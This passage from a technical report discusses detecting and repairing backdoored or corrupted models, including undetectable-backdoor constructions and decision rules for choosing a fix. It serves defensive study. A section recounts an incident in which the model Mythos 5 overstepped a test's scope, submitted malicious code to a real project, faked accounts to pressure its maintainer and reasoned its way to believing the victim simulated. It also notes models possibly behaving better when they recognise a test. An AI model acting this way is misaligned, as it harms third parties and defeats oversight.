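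Targeting internal representations is not enough either. BEEAR looks for suspicious shifts in these representations, but the survey reports that EmbedX's developers found BEEAR offered virtually no protection against their attack.

### How far published results carry over

BEEAR's results can vary greatly between models, even on a kind of backdoor that the method should suit. Li and colleagues applied it to the Shakespeare backdoor and measured how often each model complied with harmful requests. The rate fell from 52% to zero in Qwen3-4B, but only from 88% to 55% in Llama-3.2-3B, and it hardly changed in the 1-billion-parameter Llama. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B, it rose by 20 percentage points on one of the two sets of test requests. This is probably because BEEAR uses the model's own refusals as examples of safe behaviour, and some of the Llama models rarely refused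 anything.

NEEDLE also did worse when Fu and Gao modified it for their adapters. The backdoor still worked on 27.5% of their test queries, which used a variety of endings. Their version protected the adapter's main direction for ordinary text instead of the refusal directions, so the result does not contradict the original one. It does show that protecting useful behaviour is harder in an adapter, where the backdoor and the useful behaviour share only eight dimensions. On average, 55% of the strength of the main trigger direction lay along the protected direction.

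An attack that works on one model can also fail on another. BadEdit, which plants a backdoor by editing weights directly, worked almost perfectly on GPT-2 in its original tests. In the six combinations of newer models and tasks that Li and colleagues tried, its success rate never exceeded 40% and was close to zero in three. A defence can therefore look strong because the attack barely worked on that model, so readers need the attack success rate before the repair as well as after it.

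Most of the attacks in these experiments were also not very challenging. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test backdoors designed to evade their kind of repair. The published success rates are therefore closer to an upper limit on what a developer can expect against a capable attacker, especially one who has read about the defence.

### The cost of removing a backdoor that is not there

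A developer who cannot find a trigger may be repairing a model that has none. Fu and Gao's edit, which does not require knowing the trigger, removes an adapter's strongest direction whether an attacker or an honest developer put it there. When they tried it on a harmless adapter that had taught a model to answer briefly, the average answer grew from 56 characters to 119, most of the way back to the original model's 141.

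For the company, this affects the scores in two of the three states. If its bad photographs are random errors, or a confusion between cats and dogs, removing a supposed backdoor will probably fix little and may lower utility. The loss depends on the method. Bouger and colleagues' removals mostly changed benchmark scores by less than a point compared with control training, while CROW lowered Gemma's scores much more. Fu and Gao recommend screening adapters for suspicious behaviour first and editing only those that seem poisoned.

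## How far the cause can be identified

The company's engineers have a working model, 50 bad photographs and three possible causes. If they already suspect a pattern, such as the pale mark, they can easily test whether the model responds to it. Ruling out a trigger that nobody has thought of is much harder, and for some models no efficient test can do it.

### Whether the bad examples predict one another

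The three causes differ in how well some of the bad examples predict the rest. Schoepf and colleagues measure this by applying the consistency score to corrupted data. The score is the average rate at which models trained on other corrupted examples give a held-out corrupted example its wrong label.

Suppose one of the company's bad photographs shows a ship with the pale mark, labelled "cat". The engineers train three groups of 20 models on random subsets of the other bad photographs, using subsets of 10 for the first group, 20 for the second and 40 for the third. If 8, 15 and 19 models in the respective groups classify the ship as a cat, the rates are 40%, 75% and 95%, and the score is their average, 0.70. For a frog that a tired annotator labelled "truck", the counts might be 2, 1 and 3, giving a score of 0.10, which is what guessing among ten classes would produce.

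The score can be misleading if the models train only on corrupted examples. When those examples all have the same wrong label, a model can label everything "cat" and get a perfect score without using the mark. The engineers can avoid this by adding ordinary photographs from all ten classes to each subset. A model trained on many correctly labelled ships will label the held-out ship "cat" only if it has learned something from the other corrupted photographs that outweighs the ship's shape.

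They should also check each score individually. If five of the 50 photographs carry a working trigger and score 1.0, while the other 45 score 0.1, the average is only 0.19, which looks much like noise.

Training dozens of models is expensive. A single retraining run is less so, but gives a rougher answer. The engineers would train a new model on the retain set, which leaves out the 50 known photographs but still contains about 450 hidden ones, and then test it on the 50. If the errors are random, the new model should label most of the 50 correctly, because nothing in its training data would teach it the wrong labels. If many of the hidden photographs carry a trigger, the new model will have learned it and will repeat the wrong labels on the marked photographs. Retraining would then fail as a repair, but it would help the engineers identify the cause.

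A negative result would be less informative. If five of the known photographs carry the mark, the engineers can expect about 45 more among the hidden ones. That is fewer than the 100 that were enough to plant a trigger in Goel and colleagues' experiments, so the new model might not learn the trigger even though the old one did.

### Testing the suspected pattern on new inputs

A more direct check follows from how Schoepf and colleagues justified their measure of healing. They compared each repaired ResNet-9 model's healing on corrupted training images with its healing on test images. For the trigger, the two rose together almost linearly, so a model that still responded to the patch on training images also responded to it on test images. For random label swaps, there was little correlation. Some models repeated many more of the wrong training labels than others but differed little on the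 test images.

A defect that appears on suitable new inputs comes from a pattern the model has learned, and one that appears only on the corrupted training examples is probably memorised noise. Engineers have to choose new inputs that match each suspected cause.

| Suspected cause | New inputs | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Correctly classified photographs with the pale mark added | Many answers change to the same class |
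| Confusion of cats and dogs | New photographs of cats and dogs | Far more mix-ups than in a comparable clean model |
| Random errors | Ordinary new photographs | No concentrated errors, although the model repeats the wrong labels of the known bad photographs |

To test whether the mark is a trigger, the engineers could add it to 1,000 photographs from outside the training set. As a control, they should also add a different mark of the same size to another copy of each photograph, because any alteration can change a few answers. If the model's answer changes to "cat" for 900 of the photographs with the first mark and only 10 of the controls, the first mark is a working trigger.

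Engineers learn more by adding the mark to new photographs than by erasing it from the bad ones, because the model may have memorised a bad photograph as a whole. If so, it would still give the wrong answer after they erased the mark.

The number of photographs needed depends on how weak a trigger the engineers want to detect. If a trigger works on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance that it fails on all of $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 5\%$ and $n = 60$, this is about 5%. Sixty photographs with no change would therefore be good evidence against a trigger that works on more than 5% of inputs, at least for this mark in this position.

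Cats and dogs are hard to tell apart even when every label is correct, so the check for confusion needs a comparison, such as a model trained on a trusted dataset with the same classes. The check may also miss a mild case, since models trained with only a few swapped labels showed no clear damage on new pictures. A developer can treat such a case as noise, because the model is not applying the wrong pattern to new inputs.

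All of this was a by-product of the work on REM. Schoepf and colleagues knew how they had corrupted each dataset, and they left out models whose utility had fallen below 80%. They did not test whether a developer could use the comparison to identify an unknown cause. The comparison's main weakness is that the developer has to think of the right pattern first. A test with the pale mark cannot rule out a trigger with a different shape, and the developer cannot tell from a positive result whether an attacker put the mark there.

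### Why a trigger looks like an ordinary feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that when engineers don't know where to look for triggers, no detector can find them without assumptions about the data or the attack.

Their main example is the hat trigger, for which they used rendering software to add hats to cat pictures. Someone could produce a dataset with identical images and labels by photographing the same cats wearing real hats. Training on either dataset would produce the same kind of model, and adding a hat to a picture of a dog would push both models towards "cat". A detector that examines only the data and the model must return the same result in both cases, so it will either miss the attack or wrongly flag the real photographs as one.

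This can happen even when nobody has altered the data. Earlier researchers had found that adding deer antlers to CIFAR-10 images of other things makes models more likely to answer "deer". The antlers fit the usual definition of a trigger, since a small addition to the input produces the answer an attacker wants, but they are also a good way to recognise deer.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that finding all backdoors without further assumptions is an ill-defined task, though they do not conclude that detection is hopeless. Existing defences work against many attacks because they rely on assumptions, often unstated, and each assumption shows how the defence will fail.

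| Assumption | What the defence does | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples look different inside the network | Searches the internal representations for outliers | An attacker who knows the defence makes the two groups overlap |
| The trigger has a certain size or shape | Searches for triggers of that kind | The attacker uses another kind, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not help accuracy on clean ones | Removes examples that conflict with the rest | The attacker leaves the labels correct |
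| Useful natural features appear in more examples than an attacker can alter | Combines several models so that a few poisoned examples cannot change the result | Many useful features are rare, so the guarantee covers only small attacks |

The engineers can use the table to decide which methods are worth trying. The pale mark is compact and comes with wrong labels, so it satisfies the second and third assumptions. A method based on either assumption has a fair chance of finding it, but if the method found nothing, the engineers would learn nothing about triggers like the hat.

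### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, because an attacker wants a few poisoned examples to have a large effect on the model.

They define a feature $\phi$ as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "has cat ears" or "contains a red square". For a number $k$, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on held-out examples with the feature when exactly $k$ of its training examples have that feature. The output can be any measure of how firmly the model gives an example its recorded label. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

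$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

Suppose models trained with 10 marked photographs give unseen marked photographs the planted label 30% of the time, and models trained with 11 do so 36% of the time. The strength of the mark at $k=10$, where $k$ is the number of marked training photographs, is then 0.06. Adding another picture containing some sky would change the model's answers on sky pictures far less. To measure strength directly, Khaddaj and colleagues put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The number of marked images varied between halves, so they could see how the output changed with $k$. Their practical detector uses an approximation that needs less computation, flags the training examples that contain the strongest feature and removes them. They report that it worked against a variety of standard attacks.

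Khaddaj and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that any feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to worry about the planted one first. This is persuasive if the aim is to find whatever makes the model easiest to manipulate. It is less helpful to a developer who wants to know whether someone tampered with the data, because even a clean dataset has a strongest feature. Khaddaj and colleagues mention that a few pictures of a rare dog breed can quickly improve a model's accuracy on that breed. The detector might flag those pictures, and removing them would do harm.

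An attacker with a large budget may also be able to use a weaker feature. The total effect of $p$ poisoned examples is the sum of their separate effects:

$$g_\phi(p) - g_\phi(0) = \sum_{k=0}^{p-1} s_\phi(k)$$

If the attacker needs to raise the model's output by 10 units, 50 poisoned examples must add 0.2 each on average, but 500 must add only 0.02 each. The assumption therefore seems safest when the attacker can alter very few examples.

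### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A more powerful attacker trains the whole model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

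In their definition, honest training produces a classifier $h$ that answers either 1 or −1. The attacker's procedure produces a classifier $\tilde h$ and a key that turns any input $x$ into a similar input $x'$ with the opposite answer:

$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell $\tilde h$ from $h$. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues prove one result for a defender who can only submit inputs and read the answers (black-box access) and another for a defender who can also read every weight (white-box access).

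The black-box result applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker adds a backdoor, a small component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's answer. Without the key, no feasible amount of testing will find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, as does most of modern cryptography. A defender who inspects the network might still notice the component that checks signatures, since the basic construction is not designed to hide it.

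The white-box result is stronger but covers only certain simple networks. One of them has the form

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

An honest trainer draws the numbers in each $g_i$ at random and learns only the weights $w_i$. The attacker does the same, on the same data, but draws the $g_i$ from a specially designed distribution. Adding the secret key to any input then shifts every $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ by a whole number plus about a half. Since $\cos(2\pi(t+\tfrac12)) = -\cos(2\pi t)$, every term changes sign, and so does the answer. Telling the attacker's numbers from an honest trainer's would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a standard type of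 artificial neuron, under a different hardness assumption.

The first layer of these networks keeps the weights the trainer drew, whereas training adjusts every layer of an ordinary deep network. Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The signature backdoor can survive it. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer and a modest increase in size, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes its weights. A bank that fine-tuned such a model would therefore not disrupt a backdoor in it.

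The company is in a better position than the bank because it trained its own classifier. An attacker who only slipped photographs into the dataset did not control the network's design or its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not meet their standard, because such data tends to leave statistical traces that known methods can find. Detection is therefore difficult in practice for the company, but these proofs do not rule it out. A developer who downloads a finished model lacks this assurance, and if the supplier is untrustworthy, a clean test result cannot show that the model has no backdoor.

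Such a developer can still try to weaken a backdoor without finding it. One method adds random noise to several copies of each input and averages the model's answers, so that a small, precise change to the input no longer affects the result. The noise has to be larger than the attacker's change, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan a larger change. More noise also makes the model less accurate.

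### Checking inputs as they arrive

In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study a defender that receives one input and has to decide whether it triggers a backdoor. This is easier than deciding whether a model contains a backdoor at all.

They describe the task as a game. The attacker chooses a function $f$ from some class of functions, along with a distribution of inputs. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker replaces $f$ with a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class, which has to satisfy two conditions:

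$$\Pr[f^*(x) \ne f(x)] \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad f^*(x^*) \ne f(x^*)$$

The backdoored function gives the wrong answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on nearly all other inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which pair it received.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. Suppose every function in the class returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all the others. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an original function that returns 1 on it and a backdoored function that returns 1 on a different input. The defender would see a function that returns 1 on one input either way, and nothing about it would show whether the attacker had changed which input that was. The difficulty with the hats is similar,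 since the same evidence fits both an innocent history and a guilty one.

With a random trigger and unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

Here $d$ is the *VC dimension* of the class, a measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The symbol $\Theta$ means the formula is accurate up to a constant factor. If $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, $d\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. If it changes one in a thousand, $d\varepsilon$ is 1 and the formula may guarantee nothing better than guessing.

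The defender wins by learning an approximate copy of the suspect function from its outputs on a small random sample of inputs. The sample is small enough that it will probably miss the rare inputs on which the backdoor acts, so the copy imitates the original behaviour. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects an input if most of the copies disagree with the suspect function on it.

This strategy can take far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that a fast algorithm can learn, but not for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if a certain kind of program obfuscation is possible. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how. Defence can sometimes be easier than learning. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, defence takes only about as long as running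 the tree once.

These results support monitoring a model's inputs in addition to testing the model beforehand, but they do not give the company a guarantee. A real attacker can choose a convenient trigger, such as a mark in the corner. Large neural networks can also memorise thousands of random labels, so $d$ is very large and the formula provides only a weak guarantee unless the backdoor is extremely rare.

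### False alarms from clean models

Because triggers resemble natural features, scanners also raise false alarms in practice. In one round of a competition to detect backdoored models, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors. A trigger that a scanner finds therefore reflects the model's real behaviour, but it is weak evidence of an attack.

Whether such an alarm counts as false depends on what the developer wants to know. Anyone can exploit the antlers or the tennis ball, so a developer worried about manipulation has a weakness to fix. But a developer who wants to know whether a supplier is honest would be wrong to accuse the supplier on the basis of the alarm. Planted and natural triggers may also need different repairs. The model can lose its response to a planted mark without becoming less accurate, because the mark doesn't help it recognise anything. Removing its response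 to antlers, however, could make it worse at recognising deer.

If the developer has the training data, the most useful next step is probably to search it for the pattern the scanner found. Antlers will appear mainly in correctly labelled pictures of deer, while a typical planted patch will appear in pictures of frogs and trucks that share the same wrong label. The developer can also try the pattern on a model that someone else trained for the same task on different data. A natural feature should affect both models, while an attacker's arbitrary patch should affect only the suspect one. Neither check would reliably expose the hat trigger, because its labels are correct and hats could plausibly be common in either dataset.

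### Replaying a failure with different information

A language model that carries out long tasks can misbehave because it has a bad tendency or because it has misunderstood its situation. A developer may be able to fix a misunderstanding by giving the model better information, while a learned tendency calls for a change to the model. One way to tell them apart is to rerun the task from a point shortly before the failure, change the information the model has and see whether it behaves differently.

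The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this after one of its tests went wrong in July 2026. In this cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. The test had internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

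Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", which suggested the innocent explanation that it might have mistaken the maintainer for a fictional part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation with controlled replays.

When the record of a long task grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary written by the model, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious code submission and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They then wrote 16 clarifications, such as a statement that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise or that the attack would affect real people. They added randomly chosen sets of 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16 clarifications to the summary, and ran each model 25 times at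 each level, for 225 runs per model. Another system simulated the responses to the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet. In separate runs, they stopped the task and asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications, which should have led it to stop. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

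A simple lack of information cannot explain these results. But the model's answers to direct questions may not reflect the assumptions it works from during the task, so a mistaken belief could still contribute. To check, Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after every step of the 25 runs with 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed, and judged that the observations counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, were neutral in 6 and supported a link in 1. Mythos 5 seems to have become more convinced, without evidence, of a belief that made the attack acceptable.

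The reasons Mythos 5 gave were also poor. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 arguments they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared when they asked the model whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was not human, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it cited the date being 2026, although that was the correct year. Every invalid argument they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general inability to reason is unlikely to be the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task.

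On this account, the tendency helps to produce the belief, so the two are not really alternatives. Correcting the model's information would then be an unreliable repair, because the model can reason its way back to the mistake.

Other models showed the same gap to a lesser degree. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The wording of the question affected this result. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

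The maintainer in the replays really was simulated, which is a weakness because any model output pointing this out would have been correct. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis for this reason. Only 9% of Mythos 5's replays of the incident included the suggestion that its tools were returning invented results, so the problem is probably small for that model. The researchers also had to rely on the models' own reasoning and answers, which they could not check independently.

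The researchers tested whether the behaviour was specific to one situation by building 100 other simulated exercises in which a model could attack an uninvolved outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of the runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rates for the other four models were 1% or lower. The occurrence of the behaviour across new exercises suggests a general pattern rather than a quirk of one transcript.

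The newer Anthropic models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also considered much more often that the exercise might be a test of alignment. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of the runs. The newer models' improvement could therefore come from better training or from recognising the test. If it comes from recognising the test, the defect is still there, and the misbehaviour would return when the input no longer looked like a test. A model's reasons for holding back can help distinguish the two explanations. When Opus 5 did not attack, it mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so they might attack more often where the obstacles are smaller.

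The replays also do not show what in the training caused the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks even when they reasoned from convenient but false conclusions. They describe their evidence as indirect because they did not have access to the training process. A developer with that access could run the same replay on copies of the model saved at successive stages of training. If the attacks first appear during reinforcement learning, the reward signal is the most likely cause. If they appear before then, the developer should look at the earlier training data.

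## Choosing without a diagnosis: worst case, regret and expected value

Suppose the company has to act before it knows the cause of the defect. It can retrain on the photographs outside the forget set, run a backdoor-removal method aimed at triggers, or apply a broad unlearning method meant to handle several kinds of corruption. It can also withdraw the model and have staff label pictures by hand. The table scores each action out of 100 for each possible cause.

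| Action | Noise | Backdoor | Learned concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 85 | 10 | 30 |
| Trigger removal | 25 | 85 | 20 |
| Broad unlearning | 70 | 60 | 35 |
| Withdraw the model | 40 | 40 | 40 |

These numbers are illustrative rather than measured, but they loosely follow the evidence on repairs when a developer has found only about 10% of the corrupted data. In that case, retraining works well against noise but badly against a backdoor, and trigger removal does little good if there is no trigger. Withdrawal scores 40 whatever the cause, because the company considers manual labelling about as good as a model with that score.

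Decision theorists agree that the first step is to discard any action that another *dominates*, meaning the other is at least as good for every cause and better for at least one. For example, if leaving the model alone scored 60, 5 and 15, retraining would dominate it. No action in the table dominates another, so the company has to accept a worse result under some causes to get a better one under others. The economist Charles Manski explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) that nobody can prove that any of the remaining actions is optimal. A developer can only choose by a rule that seems reasonable, and the three best-known rules each lead to a different choice here.

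### The worst-case rule

The worst-case rule, or maximin, ranks each action by its lowest score and chooses the action whose lowest score is highest:

$$\max_a \min_s u(a,s)$$

The lowest scores are 10 for retraining, 20 for trigger removal, 35 for broad unlearning and 40 for withdrawal, so the company withdraws the model. Decision theorists call these numbers *security levels*, because each action will score at least that much if the table is right.

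The statistician Abraham Wald brought the rule into decision theory in the 1940s. He defended it as a reasonable solution when the states have no probabilities or the decision maker does not know them. The company could easily be in this position, because it may never have had a poisoned dataset before and so would have no record from which to estimate how often attacks happen.

The rule also needs less precise scores than the alternatives because, as Manski points out in the lectures *Social Planning under Uncertainty* (2023), it uses only the order of the outcomes. The company has to be confident that manual labelling is better than a model with a learned concept that broad unlearning has only partly repaired, but it doesn't need to know whether retraining would score 75 or 95 under noise.

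The main objection is that the rule ignores how likely each cause is. Suppose the engineers are 99% sure the cause is noise. The rule still leads to withdrawal, because a learned concept remains possible. Withdrawal scores 30 points lower than broad unlearning if the cause is noise, 20 lower if it is a backdoor, and only 5 higher if it is a learned concept.

Leonard Savage, another founder of modern decision theory, called the rule "ultrapessimistic" in 1951. He warned that it could lead people to act as if they were completely ignorant, however much relevant evidence they had gathered. Manski, in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), says this happens in choices between medical treatments, where following the worst-case rule can mean ignoring the results of a clinical trial. The company would have the same problem if its tests made a learned concept very unlikely without ruling it out,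 because the lowest score in each row would stay the same.

Excluding a cause can change the choice. Without the learned-concept column, the lowest scores are 10, 25, 60 and 40, and the company chooses broad unlearning. If the company lists every remote possibility, one of them may determine the choice, but if it leaves out a real cause, the security levels are false. Manski notes that decision theory assumes the decision maker can list all the possible states, and does not cover those that nobody has thought of.

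A developer can keep some of the rule's protection without being so cautious. *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, Sniedovich's tutorial on the rule, describes versions in which an action has to meet a minimum requirement in every state. If the company cannot tolerate a score below 30, it can rule out both retraining and trigger removal, then use probabilities to choose between broad unlearning and withdrawal. With a minimum of 40, only withdrawal would qualify. The company has to decide how bad an outcome it could accept, which it may find easier than estimating the chance of an attack. This approach suits cases where there is a definite limit, such as a medical classifier that would do more harm than good below a certain accuracy.

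### Minimax regret

Savage suggested comparing each action with the best that the company could have done if it had known the cause. The *regret* of an action is its shortfall from the best score in that column, and the rule chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest:

$$R(a,s) = \max_d u(d,s) - u(a,s), \qquad \min_a \max_s R(a,s)$$

Here $d$ ranges over all the available actions. The best scores are 85 under noise, 85 under a backdoor and 40 under a learned concept. Subtracting each action's scores from these gives the following regrets.

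| Action | Noise | Backdoor | Learned concept | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 0 | 75 | 10 | 75 |
| Trigger removal | 60 | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Broad unlearning | 15 | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Withdraw the model | 45 | 45 | 0 | 45 |

Broad unlearning has the smallest maximum regret, 25 points, although it is not the best action for any of the causes. Withdrawal does worse by this rule because its regret is 45 points if the cause is noise or a backdoor. A learned concept matters less than under the worst-case rule because all four actions do badly against it, so the company cannot lose much by choosing the wrong one.

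Manski prefers this rule when the decision maker has no credible probabilities, because the largest regret measures how much the decision maker can lose by not knowing the true state. If an action's largest regret is small, its result will be close to the best achievable whatever the cause turns out to be. The two rules always agree if the best achievable score is the same for every cause. For the company, that score is 85 for two of the causes and 40 for the third, so the rules may disagree.

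The regret rule also responds better to evidence. Manski reports that in clinical trials with equal numbers of patients on each treatment, it usually leads to nearly the same choice as picking the treatment with the better average result.

The best-known weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the ranking of the others. Suppose a supplier offers the company a specialised repair for confusion between classes. It scores 90 against a learned concept but only 5 under noise and 5 under a backdoor. The best score against a learned concept rises from 40 to 90, so the regret of every existing action rises by 50 points in that case. The largest regret is now 55 for broad unlearning, 50 for withdrawal and 80 for the new repair. Under this rule, the company should now withdraw the model, even though it would not choose the new repair.

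The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a serious defect in 1954. He argued that the presence of an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others, a principle known as the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) notes that the weakness has been known since Savage's original paper. Removing an option can also change preferences among those that remain. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player who minimises regret is indifferent between three of her four actions, but when one of the three becomes unavailable, she prefers one of the remaining two to the other. The worst-case rule and expected value do not have this problem, because they score each action independently of the others.

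In practice, an engineer could get the company to withdraw the model by adding the supplier's repair to the list, or to keep the model by leaving that repair off.

There are two main replies. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that a rule can't be judged by a consistency principle alone, because the context of the decision also matters. The new repair is arguably relevant to the company's decision even if nobody uses it, because it shows that a learned concept can be fixed. A company that leaves one in place now forgoes a much better result than it did before the repair existed.

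Manski replies that violating the principle matters only if it makes the outcome worse. He points out that when the rule selects a single action, no other action dominates it, so the company will never choose something that is certain to be no better than an alternative and might be worse. This is a good answer to the charge that the rule leads to plainly bad choices, but someone could still influence the result by editing the list.

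That opportunity is limited, however, because other options affect an action's regret only through the best score in each column. Adding an option that is never strictly the best for any cause leaves every existing regret unchanged. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) includes a version of this property among the axioms that characterise its regret rule. *Maximin Safety* (2015) adds that the property protects the rule from the *decoy effect*, in which adding an inferior option makes another one look more attractive. The company should therefore search hardest for missing repairs that might be the best for some cause. A repair that is second best everywhere doesn't change how the others compare, but it may still be worth listing because it can rank first itself, as broad unlearning does here.

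### Splitting users between two repairs

The company may also be able to use more than one repair. Manski studied a planner who has to assign each patient to one of two treatments without knowing which is better. A planner who uses the regret rule and aims for the highest average benefit always gives each treatment to some of the patients. Giving everyone the same treatment risks choosing the worse one for all of them, and splitting the patients limits that loss.

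The company could similarly send a share $q$ of its users' pictures to a model repaired by trigger removal and the rest to one repaired by broad unlearning. The average regret would be $15 + 45q$ under noise and $25 - 25q$ under a backdoor. Both are about 21.4 when $q$ is one seventh, compared with a largest regret of 25 for broad unlearning alone. At that share, the regret under a learned concept is about 7.

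This calculation assumes that the average score over all users is what matters, which is more convincing if the defect is noise than if it is a backdoor. An attacker who knows the trigger could submit the same picture repeatedly until it reached a model that still responded to the trigger. Running two models also costs more than running one, and 3.6 points may not justify the expense.

### Expected value

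Both rules so far leave out the probability of each cause. If the company can estimate these probabilities, it can calculate the average score of each action, weighted by how likely each cause is, and choose the highest:

$$\max_a \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Suppose the engineers think the probability of noise is 0.7, that of a backdoor is 0.1 and that of a learned concept is 0.2. The expected score of retraining is then

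$$0.7 \times 85 + 0.1 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 30 = 66.5$$

Broad unlearning gets 62, withdrawal 40 and trigger removal 30, so the company should retrain. Retraining has a 10% chance of scoring only 10, but its high score in the most likely case outweighs that risk.

The choice is quite sensitive to the estimated probability of a backdoor. If this probability is $b$ and the probability of a learned concept stays at 0.2, the probability of noise is $0.8 - b$. The expected scores are then as follows.

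| Action | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Retrain | $74 - 75b$ |
| Trigger removal | $24 + 60b$ |
| Broad unlearning | $63 - 10b$ |
| Withdraw the model | $40$ |

Retraining and broad unlearning have equal expected value when $74 - 75b = 63 - 10b$, which gives $b = 11/65$, or about 0.17. Above that, broad unlearning is better, until trigger removal matches it when $24 + 60b = 63 - 10b$, at $b = 39/70$, or about 0.56, and is better beyond that point. The engineers' estimate of 0.1 is only seven percentage points below the first threshold, so they would need a good reason to believe 0.1 and not 0.2. If they are sure that $b$ lies between 0.2 and 0.5, they do not need a precise figure, because broad unlearning is best throughout that range.

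Withdrawal is never the best choice in this calculation. Broad unlearning scores at least 60 unless the cause is a learned concept, when it scores 35. If $c$ is the probability of a learned concept, the expected score for broad unlearning is at least $60 - 25c$, which is above withdrawal's 40 whenever $c$ is below 0.8. By expected value, the company should withdraw the model only if it is at least 80% sure that the cause is a learned concept.

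The result also depends on how the company measures its losses. In the table, a fall from 80 to 40 counts four times as much as one from 20 to 10, but the company might consider each halving equally bad. It can express this by taking the logarithm of every score before averaging. The average is then 4.02 for retraining and 4.09 for broad unlearning, so the best choice changes from retraining to broad unlearning, although the probabilities are the same. The regret rule also depends on the size of the differences, but here it still leads to broad unlearning. The worst-case rule still leads to withdrawal, because taking logarithms does not change the order of the scores.

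Expected value is most convincing when the probabilities come from experience. A firm that had investigated hundreds of similar defects could use the share that turned out to be backdoors as its probability. If that share stayed the same, choosing by expected value would give the firm the best average result over many repairs. A company facing its first suspicious dataset has to estimate the probabilities by judgement.

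The classic argument for using the rule even then is Savage's 1954 proof that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising an expected value, using some set of personal probabilities. People who accept his conditions therefore cannot avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. But minimax regret has a similar defence. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* cites eight conditions, proposed by the economist Jörg Stoye, that together imply the regret rule. A developer would have to decide which conditions to accept before choosing a rule.

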